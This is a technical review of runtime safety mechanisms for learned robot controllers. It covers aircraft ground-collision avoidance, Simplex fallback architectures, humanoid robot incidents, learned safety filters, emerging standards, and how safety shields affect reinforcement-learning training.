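The Air Force Research Laboratory tested the system on 103 flights before it entered service. The system made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, so under similar conditions it would fail in fewer than about 0.18% of pull-ups, with 95% confidence. This is strong evidence for a system that acts only in rare emergencies, but far too little to show that it meets the standard for commercial aviation. Hobbs and colleagues put that standard at one failure in a billion flight hours, at least 100 times stricter than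 PL d.

AFRL's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop it, counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents involving the F-22. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, while Lockheed Martin counts one, citing a separate analysis by the US defence department. In one disputed case, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot recovered the aircraft. The F-22 also has a simpler version of the system, which uses a minimum altitude set in advance by the pilot instead of a terrain map.

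Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of saves and the number of times the system should have acted but did not. Missing totals had already delayed the programme once. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician and pilot who reviewed it in 2003, found that the accident data used against it had no denominators. After adding flying hours, he concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated.

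Like the filter on the H1, Auto GCAS protects only against the hazards its designers built it to handle. Kevin Price, an expert on fighter aircraft at AFRL, considers the problem of ground collisions "essentially solved" for the F-16 versions that first received the system. It does not prevent mid-air collisions, which caused about 24% of F-16 losses. AFRL developed software that covers both kinds of collision, but its use depended on a suitable data link between aircraft.

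The US Navy is following the Air Force. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy believes such a system could have prevented several fatal crashes. One squadron made 16 flights over desert and mountains only to check that a related system for older F/A-18s did not activate unnecessarily. In 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin installing Auto GCAS on its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

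### A learned pilot with a human backup

In those aircraft, the unverified controller was a person. The X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16, shows that similar protection can work with a learned controller. In late 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force's test pilot school installed machine-learning agents in it. DARPA (2023) reported no major issues in the first flights but some differences from the simulations.

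Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team then changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The flights included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. At that speed, an aircraft covers 2,000 feet in just over a second. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

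An older, automatic system of "safety trips" also protected the aircraft. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news outlet The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added the AI. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said the trips "protect the airplane very, very well", and that every test carried no more risk than flying an F-16 normally.

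This is the main advantage Sha claimed for Simplex: engineers could keep rewriting the advanced controller without proving the protection again. The safety pilots never used their switch, but the accounts do not give the number of automatic trips, so it is unclear how often the AI needed correcting. The system also relied on a trained human as its last fallback.

The aircraft results transfer only partly to robots near people. An aircraft about to hit the ground can nearly always escape by climbing, but a robot in a crowded room may have no safe direction to move. The ground is also fixed and mapped, while people move unpredictably. A robot has less time to react, too. The F-16 in the 2016 rescue fell for almost ten seconds, whereas a robot's joint can reach a dangerous speed within 20 milliseconds. Aircraft in flight do not touch anything, so their dynamics change smoothly. A walking robot's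 dynamics change abruptly with every step, and Muraccioli and colleagues suspect their filter lost accuracy at these changes.

### Humanoids that lost control

Robot incidents are weaker evidence than experiments because most accounts come from short videos and press reports. The accounts also lack total operating hours, so engineers can't use them to calculate how often robots fail. They are still useful for identifying situations in which engineers might need protection.

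In the best-explained case, in July 2025, an H1 hanging from a crane thrashed so violently that the crane collapsed, narrowly missing technicians, according to *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. VnExpress quotes the explanation of Cix Liv, whose team was developing robots for remote-controlled fights: "we ran a full body policy while the feet weren't touching the ground". No independent investigation has confirmed this, but it is plausible. A walking policy is trained with the ground pushing back when it moves a leg. In the air, its movements do not correct the body's position as they did in training, so it may keep making larger ones.

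If the explanation is right, a simple check that kept the policy from starting until the feet were carrying weight could have prevented the accident. In Simplex terms, the robot was outside the recoverable region from the start. A torque filter might have been unreliable because it could have made the same error as the policy. Muraccioli and colleagues' H1 filter estimates the body's velocity by treating a point of contact with the ground as stationary, and Morton and colleagues' filter needs data on which feet are on the floor.

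A speed limit in the motor drives does not need that information. It would probably have been the most useful layer here, since it could have stopped the thrashing whatever its cause. Cutting the power is also reasonable when a crane is holding the robot, because the robot cannot fall over.

A similar video had appeared two months earlier, showing an H1 flailing on a support frame in a Chinese factory. heise online's *Malfunction* reports that nobody was hurt and that engineers switched the robot off in time. Ngo (2025), in *Which humanoid robot shocked the internet by attacking factory workers?*, reports instead that a worker regained control by adjusting the support. The accounts do not establish a cause, so it is unclear whether a start-up check would have helped. A drive speed limit should have worked here too, provided the drives themselves were not at fault.

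Protecting the public, or anyone close to the robot, would take other measures. In February 2025, an H1 lunged at a festival visitor in Tianjin who had held out a hand. The OECD's *Malfunctioning Humanoid Robot Attacks Festival Attendee* (2025) attributes this to a programming or sensor error, without saying which. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) records that in December a G1 kicked an engineer while imitating human movements. A kick can stay within every joint limit, so a filter like the H1's might have let it through. Lower speed and force limits when someone is close, or a filter that tracks the distance to people, would have been more likely to prevent the injury.

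More failures followed in August 2026, as teams prepared for robot events in Beijing. The OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunctions and Crashes During Beijing Robotics Events* (2026) lists robots that crashed into barriers, thrashed or broke at the waist, and reports property damage. An obstacle filter might have prevented some of the collisions, but only if the robots could still steer.

Safeguards also fail when people bypass them. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes the death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese maintenance worker, in 1981. Opening the safety fence around the robot would have cut its power, but Urada climbed over the fence and accidentally activated the arm. His colleagues did not know that they could stop the robot by opening the fence. In 1984, an American worker died after crossing a safety rail to clear scrap from the floor, bypassing an interlocked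 gate.

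## What can a balancing robot fall back on?

A robot arm bolted to the floor is in a safe state once its motors are off and its brakes are on, meaning that engineers can leave it that way without danger. No switch can put a biped in mid-step into a safe state. Its knees buckle if it loses power, and it topples if all its joints lock. Locking the joints works only if the robot is almost still and its weight is already over its feet.

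This undermines the protections in the motor drives. When a drive detects excessive speed at a knee, it can apply safe torque off, which removes the motor's power. That stops the joint but may make the whole robot fall. The drive measures only its own joint, so it can't detect whether the robot is standing, kneeling or in mid-stride.

Simplex has a related problem because it depends on a fallback controller simple enough to verify. The fallback on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum only had to hold one rod upright with one motor. A walking robot's fallback must compute where and when to put down each foot, often on unfamiliar ground, so it has to do most of what the learned policy does.

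### Upright but already falling

A robot can be past saving before it breaks any limit. A standard simplified model of balance treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height h on a weightless leg:

ẍ = ω²(x − p), with ω = √(g/h)

x is the horizontal position of the mass, and p is the centre of the ground's push on the foot. The ankle can shift p, but only as far as the edge of the foot. Engineers call ξ = x + ẋ/ω the capture point, and it obeys

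ξ̇ = ω(ξ − p)

If the capture point ξ is beyond the toes, ξ − p is positive whatever torque the ankle applies. The capture point then moves away from the foot faster and faster, and the robot has to take a step.

Suppose the mass is 0.9 m high, so that ω is 3.3 per second, and the foot extends 0.12 m in front of the ankle. If a shove leaves the mass above the ankle but moving forward at 0.3 m/s, the capture point is 0.09 m ahead and the ankle can stop the fall. At 1.5 m/s, the capture point is 0.45 m ahead. If the robot needs 0.4 seconds to put a foot down, the foot must land almost 1.4 m ahead, beyond the reach of a robot this size. Repeated 0.7 m steps, each taking 0.4 seconds, would not catch up either. Yet just after the shove, the robot is upright and every joint is within its limits.

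A monitor that checks only joint limits would not react to a state that is within those limits but from which the fallback can no longer keep the robot safe. The recoverable region has to exclude such states, and its boundary shifts with the slope, the load and the grip of the feet.

### A fallback that recomputes its own gains

Lui Sha co-wrote two papers that propose a verified fallback for four-legged robots. The first, *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024), lets a policy keep learning on the real robot, with a model-based controller as the fallback. It calls the policy the student and the fallback the teacher, because the policy also learns from the commands the fallback sends during a takeover.

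The monitor uses the robot's deviation from the commanded motion, s, and an ellipsoid, s'Ps ≤ 1, that fits within the robot's limits. When s'Ps reaches a threshold ε, the teacher takes over for a fixed number of steps, τ, and then returns control. On the real quadruped, ε was 0.65 and τ was 10.

A classical fallback uses one set of gains that engineers calculate in advance. The teacher instead builds a new linear model from the latest sensor data,

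e(k+1) = A(s)e(k) + B(s)a(k) + h(e(k))

and solves a set of matrix inequalities to get gains for it. Here a is the command, e is the distance from a temporary target, and h is everything the model gets wrong. The target is χ times the deviation at takeover, so with χ = 0.3 the teacher tries to remove 70% of the deviation. Solving the inequalities takes 10 to 40 milliseconds. The teacher therefore runs continuously in parallel with the policy, so that its gains are ready when the monitor needs them.

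The proof explains why the teacher doesn't try to remove the whole deviation at once. The robot stays inside the ellipsoid during the recovery if

(1 − χ)²ηε + χ²ε ≤ 0.5

where η, a number above 1, limits how much the shape of the temporary safe region may differ from that of the ellipsoid. With ε = 0.65 and η = 1.05, a target of zero deviation gives 0.68 and fails the test. A target at χ = 0.3 gives 0.39 and passes.

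### What the proof assumes about the ground

The guarantee depends on a bound on the model's error:

(h(e₁) − h(e₂))'P(h(e₁) − h(e₂)) ≤ κ(e₁ − e₂)'P(e₁ − e₂)

This assumption means the error changes only gradually as the robot's state changes. With κ = 0.01, the value in the second paper, a change in state can change the error by at most a tenth as much. Cao and colleagues call the assumption practical and common, and it is plausible while the feet grip. But when a foot slips or lands early, the forces on the body change suddenly while its position and speed barely change. The bound also doesn't limit a constant error, such as the pull of an unexpected load, which would keep the robot from settling at its target.

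The guarantee can also fail when the motors are strong. The test above assumes that the teacher takes over exactly at ε, but the monitor checks only the current state, not the predicted next one. If one large command moves s'Ps from 0.6 to 0.9 between checks, the left-hand side of the test becomes 0.54 and the guarantee no longer applies.

The teacher also involves trusting more software than the fallback Sha first had in mind, because an optimisation solver must succeed at every takeover. Cao and colleagues found that a MATLAB-based solver gave more reliable solutions, but they used a Python one on the robot because exchanging data with MATLAB caused delays.

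### One real quadruped and one simulated one

Cao and colleagues trained a policy in simulation to walk at 0.6 m/s, then commanded the real robot to walk at 0.35 m/s. Its speed had to stay between 0 and 0.7 m/s, its body within 0.12 m of the target height, and its heading within 0.2 rad. The policy alone could not keep the robot safe. With the teacher, the robot stayed within the limits in all five published 15-second episodes, including the first, when the policy had barely begun to adapt. After 20 episodes, or five minutes of walking, the team turned the teacher off, and the robot still walked safely.

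Five episodes without a failure are too few to show that the failure rate is low. The team's other test used a simulated cart balancing a pole, with friction outside the training range. The policy alone let the cart leave the ellipsoid, but the teacher kept it inside.

In the second paper, Cai, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments*, argue that a fixed fallback becomes unreliable on rough ground because the terrain makes its model wrong. They use two nested sets instead of an ellipsoid:

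S = {e : −c ≤ Ce ≤ c} and L = {e : −0.7c ≤ Ce ≤ 0.7c}

S is the set of safe states, and L is the set of states in which the policy may keep control. If the robot leaves L but is still in S, the teacher takes over for 10 steps and must bring it back into L by the end of them.

In their test, the commanded speed was 0.4 m/s and the target height was 0.3 m, with permitted errors of 0.4 m/s and 0.15 m. The policy therefore kept control while the speed was between 0.12 and 0.68 m/s and the height was between 0.195 and 0.405 m. If the robot sped up to 0.70 m/s, the teacher's target speed would be 0.445 m/s, which would cut the error to 15% of its size.

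Sensor data update only the body's orientation in the teacher's model, which is less than the paper's title suggests. The error term h covers both friction and load. The teacher commands body accelerations of up to 10 m/s², and the proof assumes that the legs can deliver them. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the value in Cao and colleagues' simulator, the feet can accelerate the body horizontally at only about 6.9 m/s² before they slip, and the limit would be much lower on ice.

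Cai and colleagues ran a simulated Unitree Go2 over uneven ground with loose stones, trees and rocks. With the teacher, the robot didn't fall in any of the three published runs, but in the earliest it hit an obstacle, a hazard that limits on speed and height don't cover. With two competing learning methods, it fell in four of six runs. The team plans to test a real Go2 next. Neither paper covers bipeds, which are harder to protect because, unlike four-legged robots, they can't keep three feet on the ground while moving another.

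### A filter that limits the harm of a fall

Once the robot is outside the recoverable region, no fallback can save its balance, but the robot may still be able to control where it lands. In *FAITH*, a paper from MIT and Amazon, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) train a safety filter for this situation. They measure harm by how deeply any part of the robot enters a protected region, such as the space around a person, so a fall that stays outside that region counts as safe.

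The filter depends on a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the worst harm to come if the robot carries out a given command and then acts as well as it can. An ideal critic satisfies

Q(s, a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′, a′)}

where h(s) is now the harm in the current state (negative outside the region), s′ is the next state and a′ is the next command. If Q is zero or less, the robot can still avoid the region. If Q is positive, its value is the smallest peak harm still possible after that command.

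One of the team's tests uses a mass that should stay within 1 metre of a central point and can accelerate at up to 1 m/s². Suppose it is 0.7 m out and moving outward at 0.9 m/s. It is still within the limit, but it needs 0.9²/2 = 0.405 m to stop, so it will pass the limit by at least 0.105 m. Full braking has a Q of 0.105, and any weaker braking leads to a larger overshoot.

A second network corrects the policy's command. It learns to minimise

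‖a − a_policy‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, a) + δ)

where δ is a small margin and λ is a large weight. If a safe command exists, the network learns to make the smallest correction that reaches it. If none exists, the second term dominates and the network favours the command with the least predicted harm. Unlike a quadratic program, this filter therefore always produces a command.

The team tested the filter on a simulated 29-joint Unitree G1, with 4,096 trajectories per controller. In Walking-Avoid, the robot follows walking commands near protected regions. In Push-Avoid, it also receives a shove at the start. The team compared the filter with an ordinary walking policy and with the same policy plus a barrier filter on its walking speed. A higher barrier gain lets the robot approach a protected region faster.

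| Controller | Safe in Walking-Avoid | Return in Walking-Avoid | Safe in Push-Avoid | Mean deepest intrusion when every controller failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 0.253 m |
| Barrier filter, gain 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 0.172 m |
| Barrier filter, gain 0.1 | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 0.175 m |
| Barrier filter, gain 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 0.165 m |
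| Barrier filter, gain 5 | 94.80% | 2,373 | 60.11% | 0.166 m |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 0.153 m |

In Walking-Avoid, FAITH had only two unsafe trajectories and kept 97% of the unfiltered policy's return (total reward). In Push-Avoid, it was far safer than no filter, but the robot still entered the protected region after about one shove in seven. FAITH had only 38 fewer unsafe trajectories out of 4,096 than the best barrier filter, a difference that could be due to chance. The barrier filters were also fairly weak baselines, because they corrected only the walking speed and the walking policy had not trained with them. Zhang and colleagues did not compare FAITH with a whole-body filter such as Morton and colleagues'.

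The team also removed or changed parts of the method, but only on the moving mass and a simulated car:

| Version | Mass: safe | Car: safe |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 100% |
| New policy trained with the finished filter | 99.98% | 100% |
| Policy trained without the filter's corrections | 97.52% | 98.44% |
| No training data from the backup controller | 83.87% | 97.66% |
| Half the maximum λ | 99.99% | 99.48% |
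| A quarter of the maximum λ | 0.01% | 95.31% |

The backup controller is a third network, trained to find the least harmful command. Without data from this controller, the critic probably has to evaluate such commands after training on few examples of them. The second row is encouraging because it suggests that an already trained filter can protect a policy it was not trained with.

The results for the weight λ are more worrying. Halving it hardly mattered, but halving it again made the mass leave its permitted range in almost every trial. Researchers can spot this failure because they can calculate the right answer for the mass, but they have no exact answer to check against for a humanoid. Zhang and colleagues describe the critic's approval as "a learned practical safety estimate instead of a formal certificate".

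They also ran the controller on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person. The robot kept its balance and stayed clear of the boxes after a light push, but after a strong push it fell away from the boxes, onto its legs and torso. Training had penalised contact forces most heavily on the head and hands, to protect the robot's fragile parts. The team gives no success rates for these demonstrations. The robot's laser scanner updated 10 times a second, so a person walking at 1.6 m/s would move 16 cm between scans, about as far as the mean intrusion in the failed simulations.

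### Kneeling while the robot still has its balance

A robot that lowers itself early enough may not need a rescue. Agility Robotics, the American maker of the Digit humanoid, reached this approach after several attempts, which it describes in *Built for the Real World*. The third-generation Digit had only a remote emergency stop. The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, but the robot fell if communication failed.

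Next, Agility Robotics added an onboard safety controller and a category 1 stop, which works like SS1 in a motor drive but for the whole robot. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* gives the controller's rating as PL d. That rating doesn't cover the robot's descent during a stop, because a biped can lower itself only while its balancing software still works. Agility Robotics kept every Digit it deployed behind physical barriers.

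Agility Robotics announced Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 and intends it to work near people, at a safe distance, without barriers. The company says the robot responds to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position" (Pearl, 2026, *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans*). In the promotional video, it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*). An Nvidia computer on the robot runs the software that detects people. According to Koetsier (2026, *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*), the robot will ship in 2027, and a supervisor will also be able to stop it with a handheld pendant from FORT Robotics.

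Kneeling gives a biped something close to an arm's safe state. A robot that rests stably on its folded legs doesn't have to balance, so cutting the power shouldn't make it fall. Kneeling also reduces the energy of a fall, which would halve if the centre of mass dropped from 0.9 to 0.45 m.

However, the robot needs time to get down. Even in free fall, a drop of 0.45 m takes 0.3 seconds, and a controlled descent takes longer. If detection and kneeling together take two seconds, a person walking toward the robot at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in that time. A toppling robot 1.8 m tall can hit someone 1.8 m away, so it would have to detect the person at a distance of about 5 m, which may be impossible at a blind corner.

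Kneeling also protects people only when the robot is working properly, since one that has tripped or whose policy has failed may be unable to kneel. The public evidence for Digit 5 is mostly the company's own statements and video. Its announcement cites 65,000 hours of operation and commercial deployments. Even if those hours included no dangerous failure, the true rate could be as high as one in 22,000 hours, about 46 times the maximum for PL d. Earlier Digits worked behind barriers, so their deployments provide little evidence about working without barriers.

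### The unfinished standard for balancing robots

Existing standards leave a gap for balancing robots at industrial sites. BSI, the British standards body, explains in a notice that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes machines that have to balance, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industrial sites. In a conference talk reported in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, Melonee Wise, Agility Robotics' chief product officer, said that the humanoid industry lacked even a big red button to stop a robot.

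ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill the gap. ISS, the Serbian standards body, listed it as a working draft in June 2025 (*ISO/WD 25785-1*). By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review, which is still an early stage. It covers industrial mobile robots that have "actively controlled stability" and any number of legs, wheels or arms, on ground that may vary in height, so it excludes robots in shops and homes.

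According to DIN, the German standards body, work on a European version began on 9 January 2026. DIN also lists further exclusions, such as freezers, underground sites, explosive atmospheres and loads of molten metal. Agility Robotics proposed the standard and helps lead the work on it, so the company is helping to set rules that its own robots will have to meet. It is also contributing to a separate specification on the use of AI in safety functions, which matters for a robot that relies on AI to detect people.

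### Proofs, hardware and bystanders

| Approach | Proof | Evidence from real robots | Protection for a bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher of Cao and colleagues | Yes, if the model's error changes gradually | Short walks by one quadruped | Indirect, by preventing some falls |
| Teacher of Cai and colleagues | Yes, under a similar assumption | None yet | Indirect, by preventing some falls |
| Learned filter of Zhang and colleagues | Only for an ideal filter | Demonstrations on a G1, with boxes | Direct, even during a fall |
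| Kneeling, by Agility Robotics | None offered | Company video | Direct, if the robot detects the person early and can still balance |

The approaches with proofs protect bystanders least, because they keep a robot close to its commanded motion, which may carry it into someone. The learned filter and kneeling take people into account, but both depend on sensors and learned software that no one has proved correct. For a robot working near people, I would not consider any one of the four sufficient evidence of safety.

 

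The approaches could work in sequence on one robot, though none of the three research teams has tested this. The robot would kneel when a person approached, hand control to the teacher if it neared the edge of its recoverable region, and use the learned filter if a fall became unavoidable. The motor drives would have to keep the motors powered during the fall. A biped that starts to topple from a tilt of 5 degrees takes about a second to reach the floor, so a drive that removes power half a second after a stop request would switch off the motors in the middle of a protective fall.

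For now, distance is the more dependable protection. A toppling robot can't reach a person farther away than its height unless it is also moving toward them, and a barrier maintains that distance even when the robot's software fails.

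## What does protection cost in performance and learning?

A runtime shield reduces performance whenever it overrides a safe command, and it can change what the policy learns. A policy trained with a shield may come to depend on it to correct mistakes, which becomes a problem if the shield later fails or engineers remove it.

### A perfect filter costs nothing

In theory, a robot can learn behind a safety filter and still perform as well as the best safe policy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) considers a filter that changes a command only if the command could take the robot out of the largest set of states from which it can stay safe forever. This filter never alters the commands of a safe policy, so the best safe policy is still available to a learner that trains behind it. The filter outputs only safe commands, so the learner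 cannot do better than that policy. If the algorithm finds the best policy behind the filter, it has found the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on afterwards.

In simulated tests, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training, and the filtered policies finished level with or ahead of unfiltered ones.

No one can yet calculate the largest safe set for a humanoid, so practical filters also block some safe motions, and training cannot recover them. For example, the linear barrier rule slows a joint well before it has to brake.

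### How a silent correction misleads the learner

Suppose a knee is close to its limit and the policy commands 60 Nm toward the stop. The shield sends −40 Nm instead, the knee stops safely, and the robot earns 1 point for staying upright. If the training data record that point as the result of the 60 Nm command, the algorithm makes the policy more likely to command 60 Nm in that situation again. Commands of 30 or 100 Nm would have earned the same point, because the shield would have replaced them with the same −40 Nm. The data therefore do not push the policy back toward safe commands.

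This credit is correct only while the shield is correcting commands, when a 60 Nm command does lead to a safe stop. Engineers may switch a filter off deliberately, but it can also stop protecting the robot mid-task. The H1's filter, for example, sometimes became infeasible on simulated uneven ground, and one version then returned control to the policy. A policy that relied on the filter would be most dangerous at those moments.

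### 880 agents, with and without a shield

The most careful study of this problem is by Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. When they tried to replicate earlier studies, they found that in some, the shielded agents started from easier states or only the new method had been tuned. Almost all the reported improvement disappeared once they corrected for this.

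Researchers trained 880 agents in simulation, using ten random seeds for each set-up, and tested the trained agents with the shield on and off. One task was to keep a pendulum within 1 radian of upright. The others were to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, with a speed limit that fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres to 0.2 m/s at the dock.

For docking, the team compared Simplex switching with barrier filters. Each had an explicit version, with a safe set defined in advance, and an implicit version, which simulated the fallback controller at run time. They also used two learning algorithms: PPO, which learns from the current policy's actions, and SAC, which also reuses stored data from earlier policies.

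These are the results for PPO on two-dimensional docking with an explicit Simplex shield:

| Training method | Docked with shield on | Docked with shield off | Steps in violation with shield off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, no penalty | 60% | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No shield, penalty for violations | 67% | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Shield, no penalty | 85% | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Shield, penalty for interventions | 88% | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
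| Shield, executed action recorded | 0% | 0% | 18 of 18 |

Agents that trained with the shield and without a penalty docked almost as often once it was removed, but they broke the speed limits in two-thirds of their steps. So they could dock without the shield but had relied on it for safety. Counting only successful dockings would not have revealed this.

Removing an implicit Simplex shield also lowered the docking rate, from 92% to 34% for agents trained without a penalty and from 73% to 46% for those trained with one. In three dimensions, agents trained with the penalty did equally well with or without the shield. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes become dependent on the shield, that this varies partly with the random seed, and that a penalty makes it less likely.

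Agents learned best with explicit Simplex. The team attributes this to Simplex intervening only at the last moment, which lets the agent try more actions and see their results. Agents trained with barrier filters had their first successes sooner but needed more data to reach a high reward.

Across all the experiments, training without a shield but with a penalty for violations was the most consistent method. This is reasonable in simulation, where a violation harms nobody, but not for learning on a real robot. The tasks were also far simpler than walking. The reward values were chosen with PPO in mind, and SAC agents docked in at most 6% of attempts in the set-up shown above.

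### Penalise, record or retrain

Penalising the shield's corrections teaches the policy to avoid needing them. If the policy earns 0.8 points for braking the knee itself and 1 point for letting the shield brake it, any penalty above 0.2 points makes braking the knee itself more rewarding. A much larger penalty could teach the policy to stay far from the limit, leaving usable range of motion unused. CBF-RL used penalties of this kind, and its policy still performed well without the filter.

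Another remedy is to record the executed action, so that the algorithm correctly attributes the outcome to the −40 Nm that stopped the knee. However, the training data then no longer show that 60 Nm was a bad command. In Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum task, PPO agents trained this way lasted all 200 steps with the shield on but only 65 on average with it off. PPO's calculations also assume that the policy chose the recorded actions, which is false when a fallback supplied them. SAC does not need that assumption, and its pendulum agents did equally well with and without the shield.

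However, the choice of algorithm does not fully explain the failures. *Neural Simplex Architecture* tested training on recorded fallback actions on another pendulum with two algorithms, one of which also reuses stored data. With either algorithm, the policy produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, after about 15 of 500 steps. When the researchers instead trained the policy on its own rejected actions, with a large penalty, it completed every run without an unrecoverable action.

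Neural Simplex also uses rejected commands to retrain the policy during operation. While the fallback controls the robot, the policy keeps generating commands, but they do not reach the motors. A model predicts the state each command would have produced one step later, and the algorithm penalises commands that would have triggered a takeover.

The team applied this in simulation to a rover crossing a field of 12 obstacles. Takeovers occurred in 456 of 10,000 trips and produced about 71,000 updates to the policy. The team then tested the policy alone from 1,000 starting points. Retraining had reduced the share of trips with an unrecoverable action from 10% to 0.8% and increased the share that reached the target from 86.5% to 97%. Even 3 million more steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because that training was not concentrated on the states the rover met in operation.

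*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) favors retraining on the fallback's actions because this needs no model and takes less computation. The pendulum results suggest that this is risky, but they come from training new policies, and a policy that already works well may be less sensitive to the fallback's actions.

Retraining the policy during operation does not invalidate the Simplex proof, but would make it harder to argue that the policy is not "self-evolving" under the EU's Machinery Regulation.

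### A shield that improved learning

In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, May 2026), a shield helped policies perform better. The policies were trained to choose both a command and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals reduce computing and communication, but the system may become unstable in the meantime. The shield predicts the state at the end of the interval. If the prediction crosses a threshold, the shield applies a fallback command for the shortest permitted interval, and the policy loses 100 points.

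The team also trained policies with the override and penalty both disabled, and others with an adjustable penalty but no override. The table gives the average interval between updates over three training runs:

| Task | Longest permitted interval | With shield | No override or penalty | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.40 s | 0.385 s | 0.266 s | 0.304 s |
| Cart-pole | 0.32 s | 0.308 s | 0.167 s | 0.149 s |
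| Planar quadrotor | 0.32 s | 0.281 s | 0.222 s | 0.188 s |

With neither the override nor the penalty, the cart's deviation from its target position roughly doubled and the quadrotor's tripled. The override itself seems to have been useful, since policies with only the penalty had shorter intervals than the shielded ones, and the penalty-only quadrotor broke its angle limit in 35% of steps. Haroon and colleagues argue that a hard override lets a policy use long intervals, and that a policy with only a penalty chooses shorter ones as a precaution.

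This is evidence that the shield helped during training, but it does not show that the finished policies depended on it. To test that, the team would have had to train a policy with the shield and then run it without one. The policies probably did not rely on the shield heavily, because it overrode fewer than 2% of their decisions on every task.

Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from a shield than SAC did, but in this study PPO either chose very short intervals or triggered the shield repeatedly. Its best average interval on the pendulum was about 0.09 seconds. The difference may be due to the penalty for each intervention, which was 100 points here but only 1 point on Hamilton and colleagues' pendulum. Haroon and colleagues suggest that algorithms that train on stored data learn more easily from rare, severe penalties.

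### Torque limits that the policy never trained with

A torque limit can also make it harder to learn what an action does. If a clamp holds a joint to 33 Nm, commands of 40 and 60 Nm have the same effect, so the algorithm cannot learn which is better. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) describes a robot arm that inserts pegs, screws in table legs and assembles drawers. Its policy moves the tool in small steps ten times a second. A controller converts the remaining distance into a force at the tool, and then into joint torques, 500 times a second. The team clipped the torque only on the real robot, because clipping in training distorted the relation between the policy's actions and the arm's motion.

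The policy therefore learned to control an arm that differs from the real one whenever a joint reaches its limit. Clipping can change the direction of a force as well as its size. Suppose the upper arm is vertical, the forearm is horizontal, and each is 0.4 m long. To pull the tool back with 100 N and lift it with 50 N, the arm needs 60 Nm at the shoulder and 20 Nm at the elbow, ignoring its own weight. If the shoulder torque is clipped to 40 Nm, the backward force falls to 50 N while the upward force stays the same. The tool then pulls at 45 degrees above horizontal instead of 27 degrees, which could jam a peg in its hole.

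The team reduced the risk of excessive force by gradually shrinking the policy's movements late in training, to half their size horizontally and a tenth vertically. Clipping the movements abruptly could make learning collapse. The team also gave the simulated wrist a tighter range than the real one, which helped prevent safety stops without reducing performance. A strict limit therefore does not necessarily harm learning.

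On the real arm, camera-based versions of the policies succeeded in 85% of peg trials (55% in simulation), 56% of table-leg trials (44% in simulation) and 15% of drawer trials (84% in simulation). These figures do not isolate the effect of torque clipping, because friction, contact and camera images also differed. Chen and colleagues clamped the torque in both training and deployment, and their quadruped still learned to walk, so the limit does not always have to be left out of training.

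### Fewer needless takeovers

The performance lost to a Simplex takeover depends on how long the fallback stays in control. In the rover test, the fallback had control for an average of 16 seconds per affected trip. It stopped the rover, turned it to a random safe heading and drove it until every obstacle was at least 0.81 m away.

For its other tasks, Neural Simplex predicts what the policy would do next and returns control to it if the prediction includes no further takeover within a set time. Performance depends on the model used for this prediction, but a safe return does not. The monitor still checks every command, so a wrong prediction should only cause another takeover.

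*Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) mixes the commands of the learned policy and the fallback controller to avoid sudden takeovers. The mixture needs its own safety check because two safe commands can combine into an unsafe one. For example, if the policy steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, an equal mixture would drive the robot straight into the post.

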